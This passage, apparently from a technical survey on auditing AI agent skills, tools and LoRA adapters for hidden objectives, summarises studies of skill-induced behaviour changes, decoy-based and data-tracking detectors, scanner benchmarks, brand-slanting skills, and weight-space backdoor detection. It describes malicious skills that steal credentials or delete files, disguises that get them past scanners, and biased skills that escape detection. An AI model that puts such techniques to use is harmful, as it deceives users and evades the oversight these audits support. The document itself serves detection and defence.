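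Before correction, at least one version of the skills appeared to help in four of five areas of business, with a 95% interval entirely above zero. After Holm's correction, the p-values for the best results in those areas ranged from 0.0501 to 0.11, so none was significant at the 0.05 level. The 0.0501, for car insurance, came from the sign-flip test, and a t-test on the same data gave 0.046. Because the choice of test can change the conclusion, the auditor should specify the test in the plan, before seeing the results.

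Some audits measure so many behaviours that even Holm's method would miss most real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the flagged results. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) used it to look for behaviours associated with agents running a harmful payload. The method suits an initial search, provided the auditor retests the findings on new runs.

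In several areas of Kang and colleagues' study, the runs without skills were older than the runs with them, and the company hosting the model could have changed it in between. In a pilot on 24 tasks, new runs without a skill passed 25.8% of the time, while older runs of the same tasks passed 33.8%. With so few tasks, some of that gap may be chance, but it is larger than any of the gains in the four areas. Auditors can avoid most of this risk by alternating runs with and without the component over the same period.

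### Testing for any difference at all

Counting behaviours only works for those the auditor thought to count. A two-sample test is broader because it checks whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents such a test for companies that offer access to open models, so that customers can check whether they are getting the original model or an altered version.

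1. Choose a set of prompts, such as 25, and collect about ten answers to each from the original model and ten from the company's service.
2. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word).
3. Average the similarity within the original model's answers (A), within the service's answers (B) and between the two sets (C), then calculate A + B − 2C. If both sets come from the same source, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. If A is 12, B is 14 and C is 10, the result is 6.
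4. Mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two new sets and repeat the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. If about five of the random deals give 6 or more, the p-value is about 0.005.

Step 3 estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between two distributions. For step 4, Gao and colleagues mostly drew extra samples from the original model, and they offer the shuffling method for cases where such samples are expensive. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models. They then tried it on 31 commercial services, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the published models.

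The test needs only the text of the answers. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative that takes one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it against typically 100 answers from a local copy of the original model. That method requires the local model's probabilities for each token, so an auditor could not use it with a host whose weights are private.

For a component, the two sets would be the host's outputs with and without it. Almost any component the host uses will change the host's wording, so a significant result is weak evidence of a hidden objective. The test is more informative where the auditor expects no change, such as when checking whether a hosted model has changed between two batches of runs without the component, or whether an update that supposedly corrects a typo has changed anything else. The answers in Gao and colleagues' tests were short, at 50 to 250 tokens, and an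 agent's trace may be many times longer.

An auditor can also narrow the test by changing the measure of similarity. If two answers count as similar only when both recommend the favoured brand, the calculation in step 3 estimates the squared difference between the recommendation rates with and without the component. For the shopping tool, the test becomes another way to compare 15% with 27%, and the squared difference is 0.12², or 0.0144. A broad measure can reveal changes that nobody predicted but doesn't identify them, so it makes sense to search broadly first and then test a specific behaviour on new runs.

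## How much do ordinary components change their host?

Ordinary components change their hosts a great deal, often without affecting whether the host completes its task. An auditor who compares a host with and without a component will therefore almost always find differences, even if the component has no hidden objective. Most of the evidence concerns skills, and much of it comes from software work.

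### Comparing traces step by step

Most evaluations of a skill report only how much it changes the pass rate. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also compares traces. It uses 49 tasks from *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), a public benchmark that pairs software tasks with relevant skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted each task once with the skill and once without, and a program compared the two traces in four steps.

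1. The program turns each trace into a list of events of five types: reading, writing, running a command, searching and thinking.
2. Fixed rules divide the list into five phases. Orientation is everything before the first write. Implementation covers edits, validation covers tests and builds, and debugging covers edits after a failed test. Finalisation covers the last actions, after the tests pass or as the agent stops.
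3. The program lines up phases of the same type, allowing for one trace having more rounds of testing than the other. Within each pair of phases, it matches passages of reasoning that use similar words and compares the actions that followed them. It records a divergence if the agent worked on a different file, wrote different content, got a different result or took an action in only one of the traces.
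4. A further set of rules checks each divergence for five patterns of influence. One divergence can fit several patterns or none.

Step 3 would miss a file that the agent wrote only when it had the skill, because the other trace contains nothing to match it with, so a separate check adds these files. In a task about writing safer shell scripts, for example, the agent wrote a file of tests only when it had the skill. Such writes made up 112 of the 696 divergences, or more than two per task. Many produced configuration files, documentation or extra tests that nobody had requested.

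The five patterns occurred 522 times in total:

| Pattern | What the rules look for | Classed as | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural scaffolding | The agent follows a step from the skill that it otherwise leaves out | Constructive | 11 |
| Edge-case prompting | The agent adds a safeguard that the skill lists | Constructive | 186 |
| Redundant exploration | The agent does more work and reaches much the same result | Neutral | 42 |
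| Surface anchoring | The agent copies text from the skill that doesn't suit the project | Destructive | 184 |
| Concept bleed | The agent adds material from the skill that the task didn't ask for | Destructive | 99 |

The pass rate rose by an average of only 0.3 percentage points, and it did not change on 45 of the 49 tasks. One reason is that the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests on 37 tasks without a skill, which left little room for improvement. Those 37 tasks contained 80% of the pattern instances.

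Token use changed more. On 12 of the 37 tasks, the agent used at least one and a half times as many tokens with the skill and gained nothing. On one of these, building a financial model, it used 6.8 times as many. It finished the main work in both runs, but with the skill it then ran a long series of extra checks.

### Why these counts do not isolate the skill's effect

Zhou and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, so they could not measure how much results vary between identical runs. That variation could be large. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) found that an agent given the same question ten times took, on average, 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions.

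Chance could also explain where the divergences occurred. Of these, 84% occurred during orientation and implementation, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that skills mainly affect what an agent pays attention to early on. But *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) traced 60% of the divergence between repeated runs of identical setups to the first two steps.

Some of the token counts look like noise too. In one task, the agent with the skill used about 1% as many tokens as the agent without it, and both passed half of the tests. The skill could have saved that much work, but an unusually long run without it or an error in the counts seems at least as likely. The 0.3-point rise in the pass rate is too small to interpret. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting a gain of even one point on a benchmark of 500 tasks takes about 36 runs.

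The check for extra files adds its own bias. It looks for files that the agent wrote only with the skill, but not for files that it wrote only without the skill. Even a skill that did nothing would therefore appear to add files.

Nobody compared the pattern labels with human judgements, and two cases suggest the labels can mislead. In the shell-script task, the agent copied a template from the skill almost word for word. The rules labelled this surface anchoring ten times, yet the pass rate rose from 73% to 91%, and some of the copied text was correct. In the only task where the skill lowered the pass rate, from 100% to 80%, the rules detected no pattern. That skill's instructions ended with a step to commit and document the work. According to Zhou and colleagues, the agent stopped there, whereas without the skill it kept testing.

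The 696 divergences are therefore differences between pairs of runs, and an unknown share of them would have appeared anyway. Zhou and colleagues call the comparison descriptive rather than causal.

### Studies that allow for chance

Better-controlled studies also find that skills change behaviour. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to 83 public skills for finding security flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. They tested seven combinations of model and agent software on 40 audits, with and without the skills. For each pair of traces, they measured the change in the meaning of the text and in the mix of actions, such as reading, searching and editing. They tested whether the average change across the 40 audits differed from zero, because random differences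 between runs should mostly cancel out.

In six of the seven combinations, at least one of the two measures changed significantly. One of these results could be a false positive, since there were 14 tests. In two of the six, the agent never opened a skill during the 40 audits, so it saw only the skills' names and descriptions. Those descriptions alone were probably enough to change how it worked, although most combinations had only one run per audit.

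OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 improved the most, and it opened at least one skill in every audit. It found 97 of 120 known flaws with the skills and 79 without them, and two repeats of the experiment gave similar results. With a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, three agents each found two or three fewer flaws when they had the skills, a difference that could be due to chance.

Even the layout of a skill can change how an agent behaves. In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) arranged the same instructions as either one long file or a short file with links to others. They ran 82 tasks five times with each version. The agent opened an average of 3.85 of the skill's files and other resources per run with the linked version, compared with 1.18 with the long one, partly because the long version has fewer files to open. The agent also passed 17 more of the 410 runs with the linked version.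 An auditor comparing the two skills would find a clear difference in behaviour, although their content and purpose are the same.

Input token use may be a more sensitive measure than success. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) compared nine automatically improved skills with the skills they started from, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. For seven of the nine, the change in success was smaller than the gap between the best and worst runs of the original skill. But for eight of the nine, every run used more input tokens than any run of the original. With GPT-6-Luna, this was true of only three.

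### Honest skills can do harm

Dong and colleagues were searching specifically for harm when they found the 307 failures they traced to skills. The researchers, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, Microsoft and the University of Illinois, took tasks from the benchmarks SWE-Skills-Bench and SkillsBench and added similar skills from two public websites, giving each task up to six alternative skills. Claude Opus 4.6 then attempted the tasks with different skills and with none.

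They compared each run with a reference run, which used either no skill or a similar one. In a functional failure, only the reference run passed. To count as a cost failure, a successful run had to use more tokens and more time than a successful reference run, and at least one of the two had to more than double. This produced 665 candidates. The researchers removed duplicates, unclear cases and probable faults in the tests, which left 125 functional failures and 182 cost failures. They then assigned each a main cause:

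| Functional failures | Cases | Cost failures | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a required part wrongly | 46 | Too much testing and checking | 67 |
| Left out a required part | 36 | Long instructions in the skill | 43 |
| Put the result in the wrong place | 24 | Needlessly heavy method | 30 |
| Used an unsuitable software environment | 13 | Repairing software the skill relied on | 22 |
| Spent too long on procedure | 4 | Too much exploration | 17 |
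| Misjudged whether the skill applied | 2 | Extra reference material | 3 |

Most of these mistakes are mundane. One task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP, and the agent with the skill forgot to multiply by 100. In another, the agent had to make several settings adjustable, including the choice of model. The skill's example showed only the other settings, and the agent copied it, leaving out the model.

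Some of the 307 cases may not be harm in the usual sense. In 87 of the 125 functional failures, the reference run used a different skill. If the agent would also have failed with no skill, then the skill under examination only failed to help. The other 38 failures are stronger evidence of harm, because the agent passed without any skill.

Chance could also account for some of the cases. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) analysed 7,554 public runs from SkillsBench, covering 1,421 combinations of a task with an agent setup. Success was lower with the skill in 169 combinations, but each condition had at most three runs, and chance would have produced about 328 such drops if the skills had no effect. Success rose significantly on 26 of the 83 tasks and fell significantly on none.

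Zhang and Long also selected combinations that seemed to get worse in some of the runs, then checked them in runs they had held back. The average drop shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9. The 95% interval for the 9.9-point drop is 2.7 to 16.8 points, so some of the harm is probably real. Their data also can't rule out serious harm on individual tasks, because they estimate that three runs per condition would reliably detect only drops of about 24 points or more.

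*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of harm and used many more runs. It examined skills that had gone through 30 rounds of automatic rewriting without feedback and without any attempt to make them worse. GPT-5.6-Luna attempted each SkillsBench task at least 16 times with each version of the skill. It solved 75.3% of tasks at least once in 16 attempts with the original skills and 63.2% with the rewritten ones. Fourteen tasks went from solvable to unsolvable within 16 attempts, and two went the other way.

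### How well can a tool name the cause?

Dong and colleagues also built SkillTriage, which uses the language model GPT-5.5 to explain a failure. SkillTriage receives the skill, the task, the test results and both traces. It first extracts specific differences, such as whether the agent saved its work in the required place or how many tokens it used for testing. GPT-5.5 then chooses the cause that best fits these differences. The researchers ran it three times on each case and took the majority answer.

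SkillTriage identified the same specific cause as the human reviewers in 111 of the 125 functional failures (88.8%) and 132 of the 182 cost failures (72.5%). Cost failures are harder to diagnose because one failure can have several causes, as when an agent repairs a broken program in the middle of repeated tests.

SkillTriage received only cases that the researchers had already confirmed, and it chose from categories they had derived from those cases, so these figures don't measure how well it detects harmful skills. None of the categories concerns the maker's intentions. If a maker left out a safety check on purpose, SkillTriage would presumably file the skill under "left out a required part", along with the 36 cases in the table.

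### A skill leaves a recognisable mark

Much of the difference between two runs is noise, but some of it is specific to the skill. In *Agent Skills Matter*, Geng, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone could infer the contents of a concealed skill from the visible traces of an agent that uses it. Their system, SigLeak, compares runs in which the agent uses the skill with runs of the same tasks in which it is told not to use it. A language model then writes a reconstruction of the skill from the recurring differences.

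The researchers gave the reconstructed skills to agents and measured success on five kinds of task, including spreadsheet editing and web research. The reconstructions raised the success rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points compared with agents working without the skill. The real skills raised it by about 9.0 points, so the reconstructions recovered roughly three quarters of the benefit. However, a skill that the model wrote from a short public description of the task, without seeing any traces, raised it by 3.3 points, so the traces account for only about half of the reconstructions' gain.

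The reconstructions also missed much of the content. Compared rule by rule with the originals, they had an average F1 of 22.8%, against 18.3% for skills written from the description alone. Recall was 20.1%, so about four fifths of the original rules were missing. An auditor using this approach on a component whose text was unavailable could easily miss a hidden instruction, especially one that seldom affected the agent's actions.

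A stricter test used three skills for finding and reading scientific papers, all with the same task description. Each reconstruction resembled its own original more than the other two. For one of them, the F1 was 19.6% against its original and at most 4.2% against the others. This is possible because the agent's traces differed between skills, even when its answers did not. When the researchers asked about a well-known paper, the agent gave essentially the same answer with each skill and with none. It used a Python package with the first skill, an online database and summary service with the second, the paper's downloaded source files with the third, and an ordinary web search without a skill.

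A host's behaviour can reveal which procedure a skill contains, even when the final answer is the same, but not why the maker chose that procedure. Suppose an auditor finds that a skill makes the host create a configuration file that nobody requested. This barely raises the probability that the skill has a hidden objective, because Zhou and colleagues' agent wrote more than two extra files per task with skills from a public benchmark, where there is no sign of a hidden objective. The file would be much stronger evidence if it also sent the user's data to the skill's maker.

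## How can a difference be tied to a hidden objective?

Almost any component changes its host, so an auditor has to pick out the few differences that point to a hidden objective. A difference does so only if the component caused it, the action actually took place, and the component's advertised job did not require it. SkillSentry, which Li and colleagues published in August 2026, tests skills for all three conditions.

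### Turning the advertised job into a test

SkillSentry first writes a capability contract, a list of the resources and actions that the skill's advertised task requires. It derives this list from the skill's description, the user's inputs and the rules of the platform where the skill will run. For a document formatter, the contract would cover reading the chosen document and saving a new version. A skill can't widen its contract by requesting more permissions, because the contract includes only those the task needs.

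The system then searches the skill's instructions, scripts and other files for behaviour that might exceed the contract. It turns each suspicion into a test plan with four parts: the possible trigger, the expected action, the reason the action would exceed the contract, and the evidence that would show it had happened. Every part must cite the skill's files. A language model checks the citations and discards any plan they don't support, but it doesn't judge whether the skill is harmful.

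Many hidden actions need something to act on; a script that steals cloud passwords, for example, does nothing on a machine that has none. SkillSentry therefore builds two environments for each plan. The ordinary one contains only what the task needs. The other is initially the same except for an added decoy resource that the task doesn't need, such as a fake password file. The decoy has a unique mark, and the system records any access to it. If a test reveals that the script also checks for something else, the next test can add that too, provided both the source and the trace support the change.

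### Four runs for each test

SkillSentry runs the same task four times, with and without the skill in each of two environments, using the same agent and budget. It records every tool call, its result and any change to the environment. Within each environment, it then removes the completed effects that also appeared without the skill.

For an effect that an auditor can count, the four runs give a difference of differences:

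(decoy, with skill − decoy, without skill) − (ordinary, with skill − ordinary, without skill)

The runs without the skill control for what the agent might do anyway, such as opening a password file out of thoroughness. The runs in the ordinary environment control for what the skill does without a decoy. The remaining behaviour needs both the skill and the decoy.

One of Li and colleagues' cases is a skill called oura-briefing. Its documentation says that a cleanup script will delete temporary files only after the user confirms, but the script contains no such check. SkillSentry put fake files in the cleanup folder and ran the task without confirming any deletion.

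| Fake files touched | With the skill | Without the skill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy environment | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ordinary environment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference of differences is (2 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 2. Li and colleagues report only the two decoy runs, but both values in the other row must be zero because the ordinary environment has no fake files to touch. When SkillSentry repeated the test, the script deleted files again, and SkillSentry labelled the skill malicious. A language model following Skill Vetter, a popular set of instructions for reviewing skills, had accepted the promise in the documentation and passed the skill.

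A skill can also break its contract without a decoy. EmotionWise, which sends text to an online service and returns emotion scores, also read local files and credentials and ran two shell commands during an ordinary run. Such actions might occur in both environments and cancel out in the difference of differences, so SkillSentry counts a violation in either environment.

Chance can still produce a misleading pair of runs. If an agent opens a certain file in 30% of runs, with or without the skill, the skill will appear responsible in 21% of pairs (0.3 × 0.7). Requiring the same result in a second pair reduces this to about 4%.

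### Deciding whether a difference is a violation

SkillSentry next checks that each remaining effect was completed and that the skill's files explain it. A failed command doesn't count, and neither does the agent's own account of what it did. A further review considers legitimate dual uses, which are sensitive actions that the advertised task needs, such as a backup skill copying private files. This review can only withdraw findings.

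The verdict is "unsafe" if at least one violation survives. It is "no verified violation" only if every required test ran to completion. If a run never reached the suspicious behaviour, the verdict is "unresolved". *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a similar system that returns "inconclusive" when, for example, the agent refuses to use the skill or time runs out. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), a study of the detectors that skill marketplaces use, likewise recommends treating gaps in an inspection as uncertainty rather than as a sign of malice.

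Even a confirmed violation doesn't reveal the maker's purpose. Oura-briefing's cleanup script could have been written by a hostile author or by a programmer who forgot the confirmation step. Another skill, Mission Control, advertised a read-only dashboard but made a shared log folder writable by every user of the machine, a common shortcut among careless programmers. Wu and colleagues compared declared and actual capabilities and found skills that read one file and wrote another without declaring it. Their classifier attributed only 8% of these cases to hostile intent.

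### How SkillSentry compares with scanners

Li and colleagues compared SkillSentry with seven configurations of three scanners. Their test sets included MalSkillBench, by Guo and colleagues, and SkillTrustBench, which contains 5,520 cases drawn from 62,652 real skills, some with attacks added.

| | SkillTrustBench recall | SkillTrustBench false positives | MalSkillBench recall | MalSkillBench false positives |
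|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector, rules only | 82.13% | 28.36% | 47.21% | 20.70% |
| SkillSpector, with a language model | 91.15% | 45.22% | 53.25% | 20.88% |
| Cisco, default rules | 79.13% | 30.49% | 44.68% | 13.08% |
| Cisco, with data-flow analysis | 81.15% | 37.13% | 51.75% | 18.20% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 97.03% | 53.68% | 96.15% | 38.78% |
| Skill Vetter in Hermes | 96.96% | 42.85% | 97.62% | 9.15% |
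| Skill Vetter in OpenClaw | 97.52% | 49.48% | 98.73% | 3.88% |
| SkillSentry | 96.12% | 4.15% | 94.74% | 2.33% |

On SkillTrustBench, the scanners that use a language model flagged 43% to 54% of the clean skills, while SkillSentry flagged 4.15% and caught a similar share of the harmful ones. SkillSentry's advantage over the best scanner largely disappears on MalSkillBench, where Skill Vetter in OpenClaw caught more harmful skills and had only slightly more false positives.

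SkillSentry and the scanners may also have been tested on different sets of skills. On MalSkillBench, SkillSentry's percentages are consistent with flagging 54 of 57 harmful skills and 1 of 43 clean ones, while the scanners' percentages are consistent with testing on the full set of 3,944 harmful and 4,000 clean skills. With only 43 clean skills, the 95% interval for SkillSentry's false-positive rate runs from about 0.4% to 12%. On SkillTrustBench, the percentages imply about 96 clean skills for every 100 harmful ones in SkillSentry's test, but only 42 in the scanners' tests. If Li and colleagues left out unresolved skills, that could explain these differences and would probably make SkillSentry's results look better than they should. They don't report how many skills were unresolved.

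Scanners did better in other tests on SkillTrustBench. *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026), in which the security team Tencent Zhuque Lab announced the benchmark it helped build, reports a false-positive rate of 24% for Cisco's scanner with a different language model. The lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* lists 99.7% recall and 6.6% false positives for AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner that Li and colleagues did not test. Tencent makes both that scanner and the benchmark, and the score covers only 556 cases and counts suspicious skills as harmful. The result still suggests that a good model-based scanner can come close to SkillSentry on this benchmark.

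SkillSentry has a clearer advantage on skills rewritten to look harmless. Across four such tests, its F1 averaged 92.95%, compared with 80.07% for the best scanner in each test. Its false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 18%.

### What each step contributes

Li and colleagues also removed parts of SkillSentry one at a time, a type of experiment called an ablation.

| Version | SkillTrustBench recall | SkillTrustBench false positives | MalSkillBench recall | MalSkillBench false positives |
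|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96.12% | 4.15% | 94.74% | 2.33% |
| Reading only | 80% | 12% | 84% | 4% |
| Running only | 8% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| No runs without the skill | 76% | 8% | 84% | 12% |
| No decoys | 80% | 4% | 84% | 16% |
| No check that effects were completed | 87.5% | 18.18% | 90.48% | 50% |
| No dual-use review | 76% | 8% | 88% | 12% |

The clearest result is that running skills without test plans caught only 8% and 4% of the harmful skills in these two sets, and 2% in a third set that contains only harmful skills. Ordinary tasks rarely activate a hidden trigger, so a dynamic test needs the source code to guide it. An auditor who can't read a component's source code, as with a remote tool, lacks that guidance.

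When the runs without the skill were removed, the average false-positive rate rose from 3.24% to 10%. An increase is expected because the system then attributes to the skill things the agent would have done anyway. But the 10% is probably only 5 clean skills out of 50, compared with one or two at the full system's rate, since most of the ablation figures change in steps of four percentage points, which fits 25 harmful and 25 clean skills per benchmark. The 50% in the table appears to be one clean skill out of two.

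The recall figures are another reason to doubt that the ablation table reliably shows how much each step contributes. The dual-use review can only withdraw findings, so removing it should never make SkillSentry miss more harmful skills. Yet recall on SkillTrustBench was 76% without the review and 96.12% for the full system. The ablation sample may have been harder than the main one, or the results may vary a lot between runs.

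The choice of language model also matters. One model, the generator, designs the tests, and a judge model interprets the traces. Li and colleagues report an average score of 93.57% when the same model filled both roles and 73.89% when they used two different models. They argue that the generator and judge must interpret the contract the same way. What a task "requires" is therefore partly a matter of interpretation, and anyone who changes one of the models should test the whole system again.

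A language model also simulates the services in the test environments, and a simulated service may not respond as the real one would. A skill that acts only after a particular reply from its maker's server could therefore show no hidden behavior in the test. The tests also take a lot of time and tokens. SkillSentry took 119 seconds and about 190,000 input tokens per skill in a sample from SkillTrustBench, roughly 60 times as many tokens as Skill Vetter in OpenClaw.

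### Following sensitive data

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Cloak and Detonate* that attackers can disguise working malicious skills well enough to get most of them past current scanners. They then built SkillDetonate, which runs a skill and tracks where sensitive data goes. It monitors the boundary between programs and the operating system. A program has to cross this boundary to open a file or use the network, however its code is written.

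1. An agent follows the skill's instructions in an isolated environment. If the skill creates further instructions while it runs, the system gives those to the agent as well.
2. When the agent or a script opens a sensitive file, such as a private key, the system returns a unique marker instead of the contents.
3. The system follows the marker. If the agent later puts it in a command, the data must have come from that file. If a program reads marked data, the system treats every file the program writes afterwards as marked, so compressing or encrypting the data doesn't hide it.
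4. The system reports a violation if marked data goes to an address outside an approved list. It also reports one if the agent, after reading the skill, writes outside approved folders or runs a program from an untrusted source.

The email skill described earlier might send its key either to the email company or to an unknown address. SkillDetonate can observe which address receives the key, but somebody has to decide which addresses belong on the approved list. SkillDetonate has no contract for each skill and no run without the skill for comparison, so it relies on fixed lists instead.

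Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on 150 malicious and 50 harmless skills, each in its original form and two disguised forms. It caught 96.7% of the malicious versions and flagged 2% of the harmless ones (3 of 150). Without data tracking, it caught almost as many malicious skills, but false positives rose to 16%. Reading a private file and using the network are both common, and the tracking shows whether the file's contents left the machine.

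SkillDetonate caught 87.3% of 622 malicious skills from public sites, including disguised versions. On the undisguised originals, it caught 87.6%, while Cisco's simpler scanner caught 98.6%. Most of SkillDetonate's misses happened because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it. Other missed skills needed a server that no longer responded or an account that the test environment lacked. SkillSentry would label such tests unresolved, but SkillDetonate can only label a skill "malicious" or "safe", so it labeled these safe.

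### Why most flags in a registry could be wrong

SkillSentry's precision, like Sentry Skill Scanner's, would be much lower on a public registry than on these test sets. If p is the share of skills that are malicious, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate, then:

Precision = pR ÷ (pR + (1 − p)F)

Suppose SkillSentry tested the 98,380 skills in which Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious ones. With 96.12% recall, it would catch about 151 of the 157. With a false-positive rate of 4.15%, it would also flag about 4,076 of the other 98,223. Only 151 of its 4,227 flags, or 3.6%, would be correct.

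| Share of skills that are malicious | Correct flags, SkillSentry | Correct flags, Cisco with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (157 of 98,380) | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 1.9% (Snyk's count on ClawHub) | 31% | 3.4% |
| 4% (the higher estimate from Liu and colleagues' data) | 49% | 7% |
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 96% | 64% |

The 3.6% is probably too pessimistic. Liu and colleagues probably missed some malicious skills, so some of the apparent false alarms could be correct. Benchmarks also tend to include harmless skills that are easy to mistake for malicious ones. But for half of the flags to be correct at a base rate of 0.16%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.15%. To show with 95% confidence that a system's rate is that low, an auditor would have to test about 1,950 clean skills without a false alarm.

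Running a low-compute search first helps considerably. Liu and colleagues' pattern search narrowed 98,380 skills to 4,287, including all 157 that they later confirmed as malicious. If SkillSentry tested only those 4,287 with the same error rates, it would flag about 322, 47% of them correctly. Testing one skill at a time would take about 6 days instead of 136. The real precision would probably be lower, because clean skills that match a suspicious pattern are more likely to be wrongly flagged. The search would also miss any malicious skill that matched no pattern.

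### Advice that breaks no rule

SkillSentry and SkillDetonate both look for an action that the skill shouldn't have caused, but a component that slants the host's advice may cause no such action. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) defines a strict standard called capability containment, which requires a skill to have declared every capability that appears in a trace. If a shopping skill declares that it reads product lists and writes recommendations, it meets this standard whichever brand it favours.

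Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how strong this kind of slant can be in *A Finger on the Scale*. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended the sports brand Li-Ning in 37% of 150 runs with an ordinary shopping skill and in 81% with a slanted version, although the products and requests were the same. In a programming task, another slanted skill raised the choice of one software package from 0% to 63%. A neutral skill of similar length had little effect, so length was not the cause. The slant also appeared in five other models, with increases of 20 to 51 percentage points in the shopping task.

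In the two main tests, the host always gave a valid answer, choosing an item from the list and using the correct format. None of six detectors flagged the slanted skills, and all three marketplaces tested accepted them without a relevant warning. SkillSentry was not among the detectors, but it would probably have found no violation. The host would read the same list and recommend a product in all four of SkillSentry's runs, as the contract allows, and adding a fake password file would not change that.

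Guo and colleagues had similar trouble confirming biased output when they built MalSkillBench. They confirmed 94.5% of their attempts to put malicious code in skills, but only 69.3% of their attempts to make a skill insert biased or false content. Malicious code leaves a record of files and network connections, but for biased content a language model has to judge from the text alone whether it changed as intended.

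A statistical comparison like the one for the shopping tool can still detect slant. It needs the runs without the component, because hosts already favour some options without it. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that commercial AI search engines favour well-known brands, and that the same page ranks lower under an invented brand name than under its real one.

Tools and retrieved content can also bias a host's choices. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) added claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" to product listings and found that the models' accuracy fell by 18.5% to 24.5%. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on a simulated platform whose interests conflict with the buyer's. When the platform listed its preferred products first, the agents made the best purchase only 75% of the time, even though they could have re-sorted the list.

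Some public tools already have a financial interest in what the host recommends. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 open MCP endpoints, the addresses at which agents reach remote tools, and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%). When the researchers queried the tools, 226 servers returned ads. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads had an explicit "sponsored" label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name. The true number of servers with ads is probably higher, because the researchers could not test those that require a login.

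An undisclosed commission is a hidden interest, but it doesn't prove that the advice is slanted. Most of the ads that Pouryousef and colleagues traced to a server's operator were affiliate links, which pay the operator when a user buys something. An operator can attach such a link to a result the tool would have returned anyway. The evidence of slant is stronger for 197 sponsored items on nine servers, because the operator of each server added them to the results.

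*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that an accurate and balanced response can still steer the user towards a sponsored next step, such as a particular booking service. The auditor then has to estimate whether the user would have made the later purchase without the suggestion.

For a simple product choice, Li, Chen and colleagues suggest changing the order of the products or swapping their names. Suppose an auditor swaps the brand names on two pairs of shoes and changes nothing else. If the host's recommendation follows the name, the host is responding to the brand and not the shoe. If the recommendation follows the name much more often with the skill than without it, the skill is probably the reason.

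## How can a hidden objective in an adapter be read from the changed model?

An adapter gives an auditor more information than most components do, because the auditor usually has both the original host and the exact change to it. The auditor can run the host with and without the adapter, and can also examine the change directly. Examining it is difficult because the change consists of millions of numbers, none of which is meaningful on its own.

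Papers on this subject often fail to distinguish three questions: whether someone planted a backdoor in the adapter, what the adapter makes the host do, and what triggers that behaviour. Most methods address only one of them.

### How an adapter's arithmetic works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method behind most adapters, which adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to a weight matrix W. Suppose W has three rows and three columns, B has one column and A has one row:

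```
B = [ 1 ]     A = [ 0.5  0  -1 ]     BA = [ 0.5  0  -1 ]
    [ 0 ]                                 [ 0    0   0 ]
    [ 2 ]                                 [ 1    0  -2 ]
```

Six numbers determine all nine entries of BA. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A. In a full-size model, an adapter with a rank of 16 needs about 131,000 numbers for each matrix it changes, as in the earlier example. If it changes two matrices in each of the host's 32 layers, it contains about 8.4 million numbers. A host of this size has about 7 billion, so the adapter is roughly 0.12% as large. Hu and colleagues used adapters with a rank of 4 to cut the file for each new task on GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB.

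The adapter compares the input with a pattern stored in one thin matrix, A, and adds a multiple of the other, B, to the output when the pattern is present. For the input (2, 0, −1), multiplying by A gives 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, so the adapter adds 2 × B, or (2, 0, 4). For the input (2, 0, 1), the result is zero, so the adapter adds nothing. A backdoor works in much the same way, although it usually involves many matrices.

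A larger adapter combines several of these pairs. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition separates them and gives each a strength, called its singular value. The small example has one pair, with a singular value of 2.5.

Some makers add BA to the host's weights and publish only the merged model. If the original host is public, the auditor can subtract its weights, W, from the merged weights to recover the change.

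### Did someone plant a backdoor?

Several detectors can find a hidden objective from the weights, without running the model or knowing the trigger. In *PEFTGuard*, an early example, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) assembled 13,300 adapters, some clean and some with backdoors, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier was nearly 100% accurate in most of their tests.

*Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) used a much simpler method on 500 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, of which 400 were clean and 100 poisoned. It reported 97% accuracy and a false-positive rate below 2%. A later version, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues' *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (2026), calculates five statistics for each of four matrices in one layer:

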